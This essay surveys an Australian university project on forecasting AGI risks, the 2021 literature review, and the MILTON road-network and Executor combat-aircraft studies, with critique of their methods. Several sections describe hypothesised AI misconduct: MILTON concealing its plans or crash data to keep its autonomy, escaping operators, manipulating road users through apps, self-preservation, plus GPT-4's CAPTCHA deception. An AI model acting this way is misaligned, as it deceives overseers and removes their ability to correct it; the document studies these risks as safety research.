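# Gemma Read and the Australian Research Council project on managing the risks of artificial general intelligence

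## The project, its people and the research it started from

"Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence" was a research project at the University of the Sunshine Coast (UniSC) in Queensland, Australia. It ran from December 2020 to December 2023, and the Australian Research Council, which funds university research, supported it. Paul Salmon, a professor of human factors, led the project. Gemma Read, a transport safety researcher, worked on it with Scott McLean and others. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that humans can. Nobody had built AGI when the project began, so the team had to forecast its dangers, using methods that safety researchers had developed for cockpits, railways and roads.

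### The terms

The project's web page, UniSC's *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence*, contrasts AGI with the narrow AI of the time, which could play chess or drive a car but not both. An AGI would learn, adapt, improve itself and take on tasks its designers never planned for. The page also credits future systems with "their own thoughts, worries, feelings", a much bolder claim that the project doesn't depend on. Salmon, Hancock and Carden (2019) took nearly the opposite view in *To protect us from the risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, a short article for general readers. They wrote that many of the controls that keep people in check work through consciousness, emotion and moral values, and that an AGI could do harm with none of these.

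The team also uses "AGI" for any system at or above human level. The term therefore covers both a system about as capable as a competent engineer and one far more capable than any human. A supervisor who checks every decision might be able to contain the first but be useless against the second.

Human factors and ergonomics (HFE) is the discipline that studies how people work with technology and organisations, and designs systems for safety and wellbeing. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), a review of some sixty years of research on human error, illustrates this work with a wartime example. In 1942 the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis joined a US Army Air Force medical laboratory and studied the Boeing B-17, a bomber with a bad record of crash landings. The cockpit design was causing what had looked like pilot error. The flaps and landing gear had identical switches,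 placed together, and busy pilots coming in to land were retracting the gear when they meant to move the flaps. Chapanis put a small rubber wheel on the landing gear lever and a wedge on the flap lever.

A sociotechnical system is a larger version of that cockpit, in which people, technology, organisations and rules together produce an outcome, as in road transport. Read and colleagues distinguish complicated systems from complex ones. A jumbo jet is complicated, but engineers can take it apart, analyse the pieces and put it back together. The system becomes complex when it includes the people who fly, maintain and regulate the jet. Analysing the parts separately no longer works, because each person acts on local knowledge, small causes can have large effects, and the surroundings keep changing. On this view an accident is a failure of interactions, and blaming one component explains little.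 Read and colleagues point to the well-known statistic attributing 94% of US road crashes to the driver. People use such figures to argue for replacing humans with automation, but accidents continue after the change, and automation sometimes causes them.

A control is any measure that prevents a risk or limits its harm. Examples include the wedge on the flap lever, a speed limit and a law on who may operate a drone.

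### The people and the grant

Read worked on transport before she turned to AGI. She holds degrees in behavioural science and law and a doctorate in human factors from Monash University. According to an older UniSC staff profile, *Associate Professor Gemma Read*, she has worked on the human factors of transport since 2006, in both government and universities. She is now Professor of Psychology and Director of the Centre for Human Factors and Systems Science, according to her current UniSC profile, *Gemma Read*.

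Much of her earlier work concerns railway level crossings. In one 2016 study on her publication record, road users kept diaries of their encounters with crossings as a train approached. When they had the opportunity to ignore an active warning, they did so 12% of the time. The researchers concluded that flashing lights may make some people's decisions worse, because the lights leave them free to judge whether they can get across. A crossing can therefore be dangerous even when its lights work as designed, and someone with that background might well doubt that a well-built AI is enough to make a system safe.

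Salmon has done applied research for more than twenty years, in fields including road and rail safety, aviation, defence and healthcare. In *Paul Matthew Salmon*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, he traces his interest in AI safety to Bainbridge's work on the "ironies of automation". One irony is that automation takes over routine work and leaves people to handle emergencies with less practice than before. McLean, also at UniSC, was lead author of the project's literature review. His co-authors included Jason Thompson, who also held a post in urban design at the University of Melbourne; Chris Baber, a computer scientist at the University of Birmingham; and Neville Stanton, a long-standing human factors researcher. Tony Carden of UniSC and Peter Hancock of the University of Central Florida wrote the founding papers with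 Salmon.

Read was very probably a named investigator on the grant as well as a co-author of its papers. The funder's public award notices list the university but no individuals. However, Research Link Australia, a database of researchers and their funding, lists an Australian Research Council grant of A$460,522 on her profile, running from December 2020 to December 2023. The entry has no title, but the amount and dates match those of this project.

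The same amount appears in UniSC's announcement, *Managing AI risks and reducing methane from cows*, and in the Australian Research Council's official notice of March 2021, *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence* (2021). By August 2021 the council had revised the figure to A$506,574.20. The increase is exactly 10%, the rate of Australia's goods and services tax, so it looks like tax accounting and not extra research money.

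According to the notices, the project was to run from 16 December 2020 to 15 December 2023. It aimed to forecast the risks of AGI systems, up to and including human extinction, and to identify the controls that would minimise them. The investigators promised a framework for designers, organisations, regulators and governments, which is ambitious for a three-year project with half a million dollars in funding.

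### Why start before AGI exists

The case for the project starts from the systems view above. If accidents come from interactions across a whole system, then making the AI itself safe addresses only part of the problem. The rest involves the organisations that deploy it, the rules they follow and the other machines it interacts with. The case also includes the claim that all of this needs attention before AGI arrives.

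In *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*, Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2021) argued that their own profession, HFE, had to start work on AGI immediately. They considered what each of fifteen categories of HFE method could contribute to designing a system like "Prometheus", a fictional AGI from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. They concluded that all fifteen could contribute something, though some methods would need extending. They were judging the relevance of methods in which they specialise, and did not test whether any of them would find a hazard in a real AGI.

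The 2019 article describes a more concrete procedure. The first step is to model the controls that already exist in a system. The next is to model how an AGI would probably behave within them and look for places where it could do harm. The last steps are to design new controls for those places and run the model again to see whether the risks have gone. Salmon and colleagues had in mind failures such as an AGI that must stop the spread of HIV and decides to kill everyone who carries it, or a military drone that destroys a whole community to be certain of hitting one target. In both cases the machine pursues its goal by a means nobody ruled out, without malfunctioning or bearing anyone ill will. The authors sorted the missing controls into those on developers, those inside the AI and those in the wider system.

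In the project's literature review, *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, McLean, Read and colleagues (2021) argue for starting work on managing AGI before one exists. They draw on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that there may be only one chance to get this right, because the first system could quickly redesign itself into something else. They add that the first controls might then stop working too, and take this as a reason for urgency. But if self-improvement can defeat controls designed alongside the first AGI, it can presumably also defeat controls designed twenty years earlier. The argument for early work is stronger if AGI arrives gradually enough for people to revise their controls as they go, though they would then have more than one chance to get it right.

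How early action is needed depends on when AGI arrives, and the team's estimates were loose. In 2019 Salmon and colleagues said it could arrive anywhere between 2029 and the end of the century. McLean and colleagues wrote "sometime this century" and cited estimates of 2040 to 2070 for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI passes human level and begins to improve itself. The project page gave 2050 as "the consensus", which overstated the agreement, since McLean and colleagues reported much scepticism among experts about whether AGI would ever arrive.

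As of late 2026, the near end of the 2019 range is little more than two years away, while 2050 is more than twenty. A government could draft, test and revise a whole regulatory system by 2050, but if AGI arrived at the near end of the range, it would mostly have to use what it already has. Read and Salmon still treat AGI as a future technology. In a survey study published with two colleagues in March 2026 and listed on Read's UniSC profile, they use "AGI" for future systems and "narrow AI" for current ones.

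### The 2021 review

Before forecasting anything, the team reviewed existing research. McLean, Read and their co-authors searched three academic databases on 26 August 2020, some months before the grant's term began, though they credit the grant with supporting the work. They followed PRISMA, the standard reporting guidelines for systematic reviews. They looked for papers containing one of five names for advanced AI (such as "artificial general intelligence" or "technological singularity") and a word such as "risk", "safety" or "threat".

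The search returned 136 records: 61 from Scopus, 58 from Web of Science and 17 from the Association for Computing Machinery. After removing duplicates, the authors had 97. They discarded 80 based on title and abstract and six more after reading the full text, which left 11. They then followed up 18 promising titles from the reference lists of the eligible papers and kept five. Nearly a third of the final sample of 16 therefore came from outside the database search.

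Half of the 16 articles were philosophical discussions that argued from existing theories and concepts. Five used models. Barrett and Baum, for example, drew fault trees, diagrams that trace a catastrophe back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Naudé and Dimitri modelled the race to build AGI as a contest in which every entrant invests but only the winner is rewarded, and suggested a second prize to make the race less intense. Two articles assessed existing institutions. Bradley found critical shortcomings in the international risk management standard, ISO 31000, and Nindler judged that the United Nations needed stronger legal powers. The last article was a survey of public perceptions.

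From these articles the authors drew six categories of risk:

- **Loss of control.** An AGI removes itself from the control of its owners or managers, during development or afterwards.
- **Unsafe goals.** People give it bad goals, or it develops them while improving itself.
- **Unsafe development.** Developers race to be first and produce a poor or dangerous system.
- **Poor ethics, morals and values.** The AGI has no human morals, has the wrong ones, or cannot reason morally.
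- **Inadequate management.** Risk management and legal processes are not up to the job.
- **Existential risks.** Humanity as a whole faces extinction or great suffering.

The review's list is a useful record of what people were writing about, but it doesn't model how things go wrong, because its entries are of different kinds. A race between developers is a cause, weak law is a missing defence, and extinction is an outcome. One bad chain of events could pass through all six entries. The review also gives no probabilities, and it could hardly have done so when eight of its 16 sources were philosophical argument. The team believes accidents come from interactions, so it was a serious shortage that only Barrett and Baum combined measures taken by society, restrictions imposed on the AI from outside and safety built into its goals.

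McLean and colleagues listed five gaps in the literature: little formal modelling, little work on particular domains, little description of the AGI itself, little peer-reviewed research overall and no agreed vocabulary. The literature did not cover healthcare or defence, even though an earlier survey by Seth Baum had counted 45 active AGI projects, nine of them with military connections. Most of the 45 had no identifiable engagement with safety.

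I think most AI researchers would not put much trust in the finding that there was so little research, because the authors counted only journal articles.

The review excluded papers solely about algorithms or engineering. It also excluded conference papers, books, reviews and anything that existed only on arXiv, the server where researchers post papers before or instead of journal publication. Much of the research on AI safety appears in those forms. Computer science conferences have their own peer review, and the authors acknowledge that conference publication is standard practice in the field, so their "dearth of peer reviewed literature" is a dearth of journal articles. An earlier narrative review by Sotala and Yampolskiy, with looser rules, had 314 references, fewer than a third of them peer-reviewed journal articles.

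The search terms narrowed the field further. McLean and colleagues complain, fairly, that researchers use too many names for human-level AI, and give seven examples from the papers they read. Their own search terms did not include four of the seven, including "superintelligent AI" and "high-level machine intelligence".

One defence of the journals-only rule is the authors' argument that governments and international bodies rely on peer-reviewed literature and may not take a risk seriously if journals publish little about it. The review documents well how little someone looking only in journals in August 2020 would have found. It contains much less about what AI researchers knew by then, and nothing about the language models that came later.

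In December 2024 the MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) presented the review, with its six categories, as the eighth framework in the repository's collection of published AI risk classifications. Its inclusion means that others find the categories worth comparing with their own, but it doesn't mean that anyone has checked them against events.

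The most important gap for the project was the lack of descriptions of the AGI. Only three of the 16 articles specified what the system would do, and one of those went little further than calling it malicious. Most formal methods of risk assessment require at least a description of the AGI's tasks and goals, and the newer ones also require a description of the surrounding system. The team therefore had to write its own descriptions. It invented MILTON, an AGI that manages road transport, and the Executor, an uncrewed combat aircraft system. The Executor extended the work into defence, where the review had found nothing.

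## Forecasting risks by modelling two imagined systems

An envisioned world is a detailed description of a system that does not yet exist, written so that analysts can look for risks in it. *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2023) contains the clearest example, the Multi-functional Intelligent Learning Traffic Optimisation Network (MILTON). MILTON is an AGI that the government has put in charge of the roads in one Australian state in about 2050. McLean, King and colleagues assumed that some people would still be driving, so driverless cars share the roads with partly automated and ordinary ones. MILTON controls the driverless vehicles, the signs and the surveillance cameras. Its goals are safety, efficiency, a better environment and a sustainable economy, and a team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists monitors it.

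### Building the map and breaking it

The researchers developed this world in three online workshops. In the first, they discussed which functions of today's road transport an AGI could take over. In the other two, they mapped the imagined system using Work Domain Analysis (WDA), which describes a system in levels, with its purposes at the top, then the values people judge it by, then its functions, and physical objects at the bottom. They started from MILTON's goals and worked out which people, machines and infrastructure it would need, and what privacy, human rights and public trust would require. They also used a model of how Australian road transport is controlled today, which came from an earlier study that Read led.

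The next step was Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST), which describes a system as three networks. The task network shows which jobs depend on which others. The social network shows which agents (people, organisations or machines) communicate. The information network shows what the agents need to know. EAST began as a way to study command and control, and researchers have since applied it to naval warfare, air traffic control and railway maintenance, according to *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science*, a paper on safety research methods. Six of the authors, including Read, worked together over two days to draw MILTON's networks, which Stanton and Baber then reviewed.

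Combining the networks gives a long list of entries such as "traffic status, from MILTON to the drivers of semi-automated cars". In EAST Broken Links (EAST-BL), an analyst assumes for each entry that the information does not arrive, and writes down what could follow. McLean did this for MILTON, Salmon checked the work, and the other authors then reviewed the results.

The equivalent for WDA maps is Broken Nodes (WDA-BN), in which the analyst takes each purpose, value, function or object on the map and supposes that it fails. The team used WDA-BN on the Executor but not on MILTON.

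### What the MILTON study found

The task network had five high-level tasks: operating the road system, monitoring it, operating the AGI, managing the AGI, and managing public relations. These contained 37 sub-tasks in total. Humans monitored only the task of managing the AGI.

McLean and colleagues measured how connected each network was by its density, the number of links divided by the number possible. Each of the five tasks could send information to the four others, so there were 20 possible links. The researchers drew 15, giving a density of 0.75. They take this to mean that the tasks are tightly coupled, so that poor work on one would harm the rest. The figure is weak evidence for this because, with only five nodes, adding or removing a single link changes it by 0.05, and tasks as broad as "road system operations" are almost certain to affect one another.

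The social network had a density of 0.51 and 33 agents, including police, cyclists, insurers, smartphone apps and MILTON itself. The information network had a density of 0.27 and 41 kinds of information. These included ordinary kinds, like road conditions, and kinds specific to an AGI, such as MILTON's simulations of possible actions, which the team called "imagination".

Drawing the social network produced one of the study's better insights, before any links were broken. MILTON would probably have no direct connection to pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, so it would have to influence them through apps, news media and social media. Personal apps ranked highest on all four of the study's measures of an agent's importance. McLean and colleagues worry that MILTON could use these channels to manipulate people, for instance by running a campaign to get human drivers off the road. It could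 also lobby governments or persuade insurers to raise those drivers' premiums.

The broken links then yielded 363 risks, 141 from the task network and 222 from the social network:

| Category | From tasks | From agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| Design | – | 26 | 26 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| MILTON leaving human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
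| Economy | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| MILTON's self-preservation | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The totals add up to 488 because the team counted some risks in more than one category. For example, if MILTON doesn't know the status of the connected vehicles, it can't manage them safely or efficiently, so the team counted that risk under both headings. The authors write that more than 80% of the risks related to safety and efficiency. Based on the totals alone, the share could be anywhere from 50%, if every efficiency risk was also a safety risk, to 87%, if none was.

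McLean and colleagues credit their detailed modelling with identifying the 73 public relations risks, which were not in the team's 2021 review. But these risks appear because they had made public relations one of MILTON's five main tasks, and a different workshop might have left that job to a minister's press office. Part of the harm they have in mind is that a distrustful public might have MILTON removed, though for road users, the power to remove an AGI they distrust looks more like a safeguard.

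The authors also call damage to MILTON's learning and self-improvement a core finding. They coded the risks by whether the break would hold back improvement in MILTON, in the road system or in both, and these three categories account for 362 of the 363 risks. This result is nearly true by construction, since a system that learns from information will learn less when information is cut off. The authors concede that the point may seem obvious, but defend making it by pointing to the lack of domain-specific research that their 2021 review found.

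### Two broken links

Crash and injury data should pass from the task of operating the roads to the task of operating the AGI. If it doesn't, and driverless cars begin to collide in some new way, MILTON won't detect the pattern or respond to it. Nor can it inform carmakers, who could improve their designs, or the state government, which could change its road safety policy, so the crashes continue. MILTON may also infer the missing information by abductive reasoning, which means choosing the most likely explanation from incomplete evidence, and then act on a wrong guess.

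Part of this already happens. According to the paper, police crash reports often serve legal purposes more than prevention. The risk hardly depends on AGI, because any traffic control centre with poor crash data would face a version of it.

The other link carries MILTON's plans to its controllers. If it breaks, the controllers can't compare what MILTON intends with what they have approved. They would still be formally in charge, but they might learn of a decision only after the signs have changed and the cars have turned, when it could be too late to intervene. McLean and colleagues list similar breaks for MILTON's behaviour, reasons, awareness and imagined scenarios. In their account, MILTON might fail to send something by accident, or it might deliberately hide a rise in crashes to avoid losing some of its autonomy.

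The authors use the idea of distributed situation awareness to explain why this matters. Situation awareness (SA) is a person's grasp of what is going on and what is likely to happen next. In a large system nobody has the whole picture, so people and machines each hold the part that their own work requires. A police officer and a driverless car do not need to know the same things, but what they know has to be compatible and has to reach the other when it is needed. The authors add a stronger requirement for MILTON, which they call "explainable SA". The controllers must also know what MILTON is aware of and have access to its data, simulations and plans.

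A user of an ordinary AI assistant could face a minor form of the same failure. If the assistant can't find a file it needs and finishes the job without mentioning the problem, the user misunderstands what it has done, much as MILTON's controllers would. This can happen even if the assistant isn't plotting anything. But the user can check for the file afterwards, whereas MILTON's controllers would need to know its plans before it acted.

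The team's prediction that missing information could lead to a loss of control depends on beliefs it brought to the exercise. In one entry, MILTON doesn't receive its objectives from the people managing it, and the team concludes that it may choose its own goals and escape its operators. Without those objectives, MILTON might equally do nothing. The team relies on Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that any sufficiently intelligent agent will seek resources and avoid being switched off, because these help it achieve its main objectives. The team sees signs of this in GPT-4, which persuaded a person to solve a CAPTCHA (an online test meant to keep out bots) by pretending to be a human with impaired vision. This example shows an AI deceiving someone to complete a task, but it is much weaker evidence that an AI would resist its operators.

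### The Executor

McLean and colleagues also forecast that MILTON, as it learned more, would conclude that road transport is deadly, expensive and polluting, and would recommend abolishing it. This could happen without any link breaking, because MILTON would have all the information it needed and would be pursuing the goals it was given.

WDA-BN is better suited to such cases because its map includes values, so the analyst can break a value and leave the purposes intact. Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2022) applied it to the Executor in *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it*. Suppose, for example, that the map has destroying a target as a purpose and protecting civilians as a value. If the value fails and the purpose doesn't, the aircraft completes its mission by killing everyone nearby. Salmon and colleagues concluded that the most critical risks arise when the AGI achieves its goals at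 the expense of the system's other values, or when it becomes superintelligent and humans can no longer manage it. Risks from poor performance were less critical.

The following year Read presented the work as first author of a three-page conference paper, *Summoning the demon?* (Read, Salmon and colleagues, 2023). The paper applied three methods to the combat aircraft and reached the same conclusion in almost the same words. The team favours using many models because one may catch what another misses. Agreement between methods would be stronger evidence if different people had applied them, but the same eight authors wrote both conference papers, the MILTON study and the final article on the Executor.

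That article, Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *When tomorrow comes*, combined WDA-BN with EAST-BL and sorted the risks into five categories:

- sub-optimal performance, where the system does its job badly;
- goal alignment, where its goals conflict with what people value;
- super-intelligence, where it outgrows human management;
- over-control, a term that could fit either people who restrict the AGI too tightly or an AGI that restricts people;
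- enfeeblement, which usually means that people lose abilities as machines take over their work.

Salmon and colleagues judge that existing defence design processes can manage most of the performance risks, but that the other four categories need new controls. They describe goal alignment and super-intelligence as risks that conventional safety management has never encountered. Conventional methods may suit these risks poorly because safety managers mostly look for things that fail, and an aircraft with a badly chosen goal could pass every test of whether it achieves that goal. Managers also need to understand a system well enough to set limits and notice when it crosses them, and they might not understand a superintelligent one.

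The claim of novelty is more convincing for super-intelligence than for goal alignment. Companies have often met production targets at the expense of safety, and accident investigators know the results well. The conflict between a target and other values is therefore familiar, although an AGI that finds its own damaging shortcuts would be new. Enfeeblement is also familiar, since it extends Bainbridge's old point that operators get out of practice.

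### How far to trust the results

The MILTON study gives no probabilities. *Applying the “SOTEC” framework of sociotechnical risk analysis*, a paper about a robot swarm for a public cloakroom, uses the distinction in international safety standards between a hazard, which is a potential source of harm, and a risk, which also includes how likely and how severe the harm is. By that definition, the MILTON team found 363 hazards. They include MILTON hiding its plans and a bus company overspending because MILTON didn't send it financial data. The list would give a regulator with a limited budget little help in choosing which hazards to address.

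The total of 363 risks doesn't mean much either, because it depends on how finely the team divided the system. The 15 task links gave 141 risks, or about nine each. The team kept to five broad tasks to keep the analysis manageable. Using the 37 sub-tasks as nodes would have allowed 37 × 36 = 1,332 possible links. Even at a tenth of the original density, that network would have about 100 links and, at the same rate, over 900 risks from tasks alone, with no change in MILTON. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a study of AI agents in the workplace, used a structured prompt to generate 8,356 risk scenarios. That is 23 times MILTON's total, but it doesn't mean that office agents are 23 times as dangerous as an AGI running the roads. That study did at least label its scenarios by severity.

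Nobody outside the team checked the MILTON models or the risks. McLean and colleagues acknowledge this, but respond that members of the team developed EAST and EAST-BL and understand them well, that the team has long experience in road safety, and that there are no experts on AGI road management to consult because nobody is building such a system. The first two points are good reasons to expect that the team applied the method competently, but they do not rule out errors that all eight authors share, and people who invented a method may not be the best placed to find its weaknesses.

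The third reply is weaker. Traffic controllers, police or AI engineers could have said whether a link was missing or an outcome far-fetched. A second team could also have drawn its own networks from the same description of MILTON. If the two lists of risks had differed greatly, readers would have known to treat both with caution. Analysts could also test the method by applying it to a traffic system as it stood ten years ago and comparing their list with what has gone wrong since.

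EAST-BL also finds only failures of information transfer. A link would count as intact even if MILTON sent its controllers a false plan on time, or if an intruder had altered the data. The researchers say they were studying the effects of information not arriving, rather than how it travels. They exclude the risks of connecting MILTON to the internet, recommend separate research on cybersecurity, and describe their results as "only a sub-set of potential risks".

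The oddest limit concerns the social network, which McLean and colleagues say included only MILTON's own interactions with other agents. The network they measured can't have been that narrow, because they counted 546 links and MILTON could have at most 64, one in each direction with each of 32 other agents. They seem to have drawn the whole network but broken only MILTON's links, which numbered about 31 by their figures. The risk analysis therefore left out interactions between other agents, such as drivers and cyclists or police and insurers. McLean and colleagues acknowledge that this hid further emergent risks. The omission is awkward because they started from the idea that accidents come from interactions across the whole system.

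## Read's own views and where her co-authors disagreed

The modelling papers have so many authors that it's hard to tell what any one of them thinks. Read gave her own views in *Managing the risks of artificial general intelligence*, a 2023 paper in which ten human factors researchers separately answered three questions: what the main risks of AGI are, which of the discipline's concepts matter most in developing and running it, and how the discipline can help make it safe, ethical and usable. There was an unenforced guideline of 500 words for all three answers together. Salmon collated the answers and wrote the introduction and summary. After that, the authors could make only minor corrections, such as fixing typos.

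This format preserves disagreements that a jointly written paper would have hidden. But it can't show what people across the discipline think, because the ten were not a representative sample. Seven had already written about AGI with the project team. The other three were Catherine Burns of the University of Waterloo, Nancy Cooke of Arizona State University and Mary Cummings of George Mason University.

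The answers are more divided than Salmon suggests in the summary, which reports "a clear consensus" that AGI could pose a significant threat to human health and wellbeing. The paper's table of risks lists existential threats for six authors, all existing collaborators rather than newcomers. One of the six, Baber, had only discussed what to do "if" AGI presents such a risk.

### What Read fears

Read wrote that the most critical risks of pervasive, superintelligent AGI are existential. In one scenario, an AGI sets out to solve climate change, the loss of species, war and hunger. It decides, "probably correctly", that humans are the problem, and removes them or greatly reduces their numbers.

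Her aside is less alarming than it sounds. Humans cause wars and climate change, but people want these problems solved largely for the sake of people, so killing everyone would defeat the purpose. The danger comes from a goal that is too narrow, as in the 2019 article's HIV example.

She also fears an AGI that looks after people so well that nobody has to work or solve hard problems. Read grants that this would be good for the many people who now live or work in poor or dangerous conditions. But she asks whether people would stop learning and improving without challenges, whether a life of recreation would have any purpose, and what losing self-determination would do to humanity's identity and wellbeing. She offers these as questions, without evidence. Research on unemployment might help answer them, though only loosely, since people who lose their jobs today also lose income and status.

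A safety manager would have trouble noticing this harm, because nothing would have malfunctioned and people might have welcomed every step. Salmon and colleagues later included enfeeblement among the Executor's risks, but a military getting out of practice is a much smaller problem than humanity no longer running its own affairs.

### What she would keep from her discipline

Read expects many traditional human factors concepts to become redundant. People probably won't be able to monitor and control a mature, superintelligent AGI directly, and the AGI will probably design whatever interfaces they use. She would still consider workload, usability and individual situation awareness, but would give more weight to concepts that describe whole systems.

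Her answer fits awkwardly with the MILTON study she co-wrote, which recommends giving human controllers access to MILTON's plans. The two positions are compatible only if people can still follow what MILTON is doing. She also doesn't mention the obvious problem that an AGI that designs its own interface decides what its supervisors see.

Read's transport work gives another reason to doubt human monitoring, which applies even if the AI isn't superintelligent. In *Humanity, system and safety*, an August 2025 interview in Flight Safety Australia, she discusses a 2007 accident at a level crossing in Kerang, Australia, where a truck hit a train and killed 11 passengers. The crossing had flashing lights but no boom gates. The driver had used it once a week for seven years without ever seeing the lights flash, and Read says he looked but failed to see them because he didn't expect them. Someone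 supervising an AI that has been right week after week could miss an error for the same reason.

Read starts from the system-level idea of joint optimisation, which means designing social arrangements and technology together. The idea comes from studies of British coal mines around 1950, where new machinery had broken up the small teams miners had worked in. Read says in the interview that a system designed this way can adapt to commercial pressure and unexpected events. She wants regulation and government to change along with AGI, instead of forcing it into old ways of doing things.

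Others have revived the idea for AI. In *An intelligent sociotechnical systems (iSTS) framework*, Xu and Gao (2024) blame a lack of sociotechnical thinking for the limited results of "human-centered AI". UNSW BusinessThink's *Why AI systems fail without human-machine collaboration* describes similar work on job design by a team led by Sharon Parker of Curtin University.

A manager can change both the software and the job descriptions, but nobody has that authority over both an AI company and the parliament that regulates it. Joint optimisation also needs time, and the project's case for early work depends on having it too. Carden expected narrow AI to become general gradually, which would let researchers assess each new ability as it appeared.

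Read also suggests that the values of sociotechnical theory could inform value alignment, the effort to make an AI's goals match what people value. These values include treating people as assets and technology as a tool to assist them, improving quality of life, respecting individual differences and being responsible to everyone with a stake in the system. They would rule out an AGI that culls humanity. They are less helpful for judging MILTON's possible campaign to get human drivers off the road, which could save lives but would override the wishes of people who want to drive.

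Her other concept is distributed cognition, which Edwin Hutchins set out in his 1995 book *Cognition in the Wild*. It treats thinking as something a group does with its tools. On a ship, one sailor takes a bearing and another plots it on a chart, so no single person works out the ship's position. Read thinks AGI could connect people and machines far more closely than this, perhaps through brain–computer interfaces, though she admits this is hard to conceptualise. Distributed cognition could help analysts trace how such a collective thinks, but they would still have to work out who was in charge.

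King, Read and Salmon followed up the point about interfaces in *Prospectively identifying risks and controls for advanced brain-computer interfaces*, published in January 2025. They found some practical controls but concluded that the field still needs a more systematic set.

### Finding hazards and fixing them

Read claims that human factors can identify what may go wrong, but that remedies are best developed with those who will carry them out. For example, a safety researcher might notice that staff have no quick way to stop an AI system, but the engineers know what stopping it would break, and the managers decide who may do it. Read wants computer scientists, ethicists, lawyers and regulators to join the design process now, "before the genie escapes the bottle". The MILTON study identified what may go wrong, but it did not develop remedies with the people who would carry them out, and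 nobody outside the team reviewed it. For a 2026 paper on drone safety listed on her UniSC profile, Read and two colleagues had subject experts review their model, which is easier when the technology exists.

The claim that these methods can identify what may go wrong also needs some caution. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI* (Cummings, 2026) examines the causes of self-driving car crashes in California in 2023. Half probably happened because the car braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, and another 33% involved unexpected actions by others. According to Cummings, developers had anticipated only the kinds of crash that made up the remaining 17%. The developers weren't necessarily using Read's methods, so this doesn't prove that her team would have missed the same problems. But forecasting failures is probably harder for her team, because the developers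 were building the cars themselves and nobody has built AGI.

### Cooke and Cummings: is AGI the right worry?

Cooke rejected the premise of the 2023 paper. She wrote that AGI is impossible because humans and AI are intelligent in different ways, and that trying to build it wastes time. She would develop narrow AI for dull, dirty or dangerous work, much as people use dogs for their sense of smell.

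Progress since then has made Cooke's claim that AGI is impossible much harder to defend, though it doesn't prove that AI can match people at everything. By late 2026 a single general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and solve mathematical problems that specialists had left open for decades. Cooke has kept to her position. In ASU News' *This ASU professor worked with AI before it was cool* (2026), published as she retired in June, she says that AI cannot replicate social and emotional intelligence or moral reasoning. Even if she is right, an AGI might not need these abilities to be dangerous, as Salmon and his co-authors argued in 2019.

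Cooke also wrote that AGI's risks would be no different from those of guns, planes or social media, which people can use for good or evil. This comparison leaves out the project's main concern, an AGI that does harm while pursuing a well-meant goal. Her question about why anyone would want AGI is harder to dismiss. It would remain open however far AI advanced, and if people used only narrow AI, and only for unpleasant jobs, they would avoid much of what Read fears from a life without challenge.

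Cummings was more worried that people believed AGI had already arrived, or soon would. She pointed to Tesla drivers who climbed into the back seat because the car could drive itself some of the time, and predicted that someone would die after following medical advice from ChatGPT. In her 2026 paper, Cummings dismisses arguments about existential risk because they assume that AI works as intended and can become generally intelligent. Her claim that generative AI can't reliably solve mathematical problems is no longer true of the best models, and some of her evidence on spatial reasoning is out of date because it comes from GPT-4, released in 2023.

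Her warning about overtrust still stands. Cooke's team found that people adapted their behaviour to match an AI teammate even when it performed poorly, according to ASU News. Better AI could make this worse, since people who rarely see a failure have less reason to look for one. Read could accept this lesson from Kerang without giving up her own fears.

Read has since co-written *Investigating acceptance of current and future artificial intelligence systems for suicide prevention* (Cox, Ivory and colleagues, 2026), a study of how members of the Australian public responded to six hypothetical systems. People were more willing to accept narrow AI than AGI. Trust, social influence and how well people expected the system to perform all predicted acceptance of narrow AI, but only trust predicted acceptance of AGI. People may have had no basis for judging how well an imaginary AGI would perform.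 But if real users also rely on trust alone, they will be in the position that worries Cummings.

### Baber: can alignment work?

Baber argued that alignment cannot solve the risks of AGI, because it rests on mistaken assumptions about how people express their values. In decision theory, a utility is a number for how much someone values an outcome, and two parties are aligned when their actions contribute to the same utility. Writing down utilities for an AGI could start an arms race, with people adding new ones to counter those it was using. An AI could instead infer people's values by watching what they do, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. Baber objected that this still assumes human values are clear and consistent enough to quantify.

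He preferred to judge consequences case by case, through narrative and negotiation. He didn't explain how to train an AGI to do this, or what would stop a capable negotiator from talking people into things.

Developers now train chatbots partly on human judgements of their answers, so they don't have to list utilities. This answers the arms-race point better than it answers Baber's main objection. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, notes that alignment strategies tend to treat people's preferences as their values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of influential research, makes the related criticism that researchers often don't specify what they mean by human values.

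The difference matters in Read's comfortable future, where people might prefer to hand over each difficult task and still value the independence they lose by doing so. An AGI that matched their preferences perfectly would bring about that future. Baber's objection therefore supports one of Read's fears but casts doubt on her hope that a list of sociotechnical values could help with alignment.

### Hancock and McLean: is the discipline up to it?

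Hancock shared Read's concern about self-determination. He described an "autonomy paradox", in which people promote AGI to increase human autonomy, but human autonomy shrinks as machine autonomy grows. He had little faith in the remedy, writing that companies adopt human-centred design only while it helps profits and that professional standards take too long to produce. He expected the discipline to be "laudable, logical, but little-felt". He also expected an AGI to break free of human limits, perhaps within attoseconds. An attosecond is a billionth of a billionth of a second, too short for any current processor to complete a step, but his point about speed doesn't depend on the exaggeration.

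Several co-authors shared this worry in a milder form. Read named time and influence as the discipline's main challenges. Burns feared the discipline was "already behind" and urged colleagues to publish in computer science venues. The team's 2021 review had excluded conference papers from those venues.

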